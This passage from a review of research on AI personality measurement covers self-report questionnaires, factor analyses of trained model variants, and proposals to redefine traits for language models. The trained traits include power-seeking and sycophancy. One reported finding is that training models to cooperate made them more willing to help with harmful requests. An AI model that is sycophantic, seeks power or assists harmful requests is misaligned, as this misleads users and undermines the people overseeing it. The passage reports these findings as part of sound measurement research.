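An earlier version of the study also had a scoring error, which illustrates how little factor analysis does to prevent incorrect scores. Contreras averaged the items on each factor without reversing those that loaded negatively. Fixing the mistake left the factors and alphas unchanged, but the incorrect guardedness scores correlated −0.42 with the correct ones, and a positive correlation between guardedness and behaviour disappeared after the correction.

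The average result is convincing evidence that these models' self-reports poorly predict their behaviour in ordinary conversation. The evidence on any single factor is weaker because, with only 25 models, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction.

### Factors in behaviour

A researcher can factor-analyse behaviour instead of self-descriptions. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, from October 2026, does this for variants of three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the version of it without instruction tuning, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers made each variant by trying to strengthen one trait, using a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, further training on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. They then tested each variant on every trait, with at least 100 questions per trait, and GPT-5.6-luna scored the replies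 from 0 to 100.

The factor analysis covered 19 traits and found three factors, which together account for about half of the variance:

- **Self-importance and risk:** narcissism, claims of superintelligence, willingness to take risks, power-seeking and sycophancy.
- **Care for others:** agreeableness and caring about the user, with punitiveness at the opposite end.
- **Honesty and rules:** honesty-humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

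Each factor had a congruence of at least 0.92 between each base model and the other two. When the researchers shuffled the scores for each trait, 95% of congruences were below 0.58. Parallel analysis supported three factors for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron.

This is better evidence of replication than two halves of the same runs, because the base models are different systems. But they still shared the same traits, training examples, test questions and judge. If the examples of narcissism also contained hints of power-seeking, all three base models could learn both together. The researchers filtered the questions to reduce such overlap, but they acknowledge that no example expresses a single trait cleanly. The judge is a smaller concern, because its scores on a sample of 1,200 replies correlated closely with those of a second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5 (rank correlation 0.92).

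The factors only partly resemble human personality. Claude Opus 5.5 used known correlations between human traits to predict how training one trait would change the others, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the actual changes. Some effects were the opposite of what it predicted. For example, training a model to cooperate made it less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests.

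Other effects went in only one direction. Training for honesty-humility reduced narcissism by 0.59 of the study's standardised units, but training for narcissism left honesty-humility almost unchanged (−0.08). If one underlying characteristic controlled both traits, training either one should have changed the other. In Borsboom and colleagues' terms, a factor may summarise which scores move together without being an attribute that causes them to move.

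These results could help the company predict side effects. If it modifies model A to be more agreeable, the new version will probably also be less punitive. However, the factors describe changes within a base model, so the company can't use them to tell whether model A is more agreeable than model B, let alone than people. In the study, further training on examples also failed to raise agreeableness in either of the two instruction-tuned models, perhaps because their scores were already close to the maximum.

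### Replacing the human traits or adapting them

Zierahn and colleagues propose that researchers stop describing language models with human trait names, because models don't fully have the six characteristics of a personality trait: it is internal, is stable over time, is consistent across situations, distinguishes individuals, influences behaviour and summarises behaviour. Researchers would ask how different response styles affect people who work with a model, rather than whether the model is agreeable. They would separately look for stable characteristics of language models, such as how strictly a model follows instructions, and test these for stability over time, consistency across situations and measurement invariance.

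They infer from most models' socially desirable scores that models hardly differ as individuals, which is a weak argument because respondents can all score in the desirable direction and still differ reliably from one another. All 25 of Contreras's models scored below 2 out of 5 on deference, yet the differences between them were almost the same in both halves of the runs, with a correlation of 0.965.

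Lin would keep the role that a trait has in psychological theory but redefine the trait for a language model. For conscientiousness, a researcher might measure how systematically a model structures its answers and whether it keeps to a required format. For anxiety, the signs might be expressions of uncertainty, negative language and hesitation. These definitions make the terms testable but could still mislead. A model that expresses justified uncertainty would score as more anxious, so the researcher would have to show that the signs occur together and that accuracy doesn't explain them.

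Meyer and colleagues propose that researchers who continue to use questionnaires balance the keying fully or include response bias in the measurement model. They also want new instruments designed for language models. They caution that behavioural tasks don't avoid response bias. It was larger on their risk-taking instruments (0.51), which included both questionnaires and tasks, than on the personality scales (0.30). Open-ended questions give a model no labelled options to favour, but someone still has to rate the replies.

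The first attempts suggest that neither new wording nor new traits are enough. Zierahn's adapted Big Five items were relevant to language models, but four of the five traits still merged across 244 models. Contreras's new traits had a clearer structure, but the scores barely predicted behaviour. Both methods asked models to describe themselves, which may be a bigger problem than the choice of traits. Human trait names could still be useful for behaviour that people recognise, as long as researchers validate the new measure from scratch rather than relying on the human questionnaire's reputation.

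A more informative test of model A would be to collect 100 messages from angry customers, have both model A and experienced support staff reply, and ask raters who don't know the source which reply is kinder. If they judge model A's reply kinder in 70 cases, the company can say that model A was usually kinder than its staff in these exchanges. Calling model A more agreeable than people would require much more evidence, starting with the same comparison in situations where kindness is harder, such as when a user is wrong and wants the model to agree.
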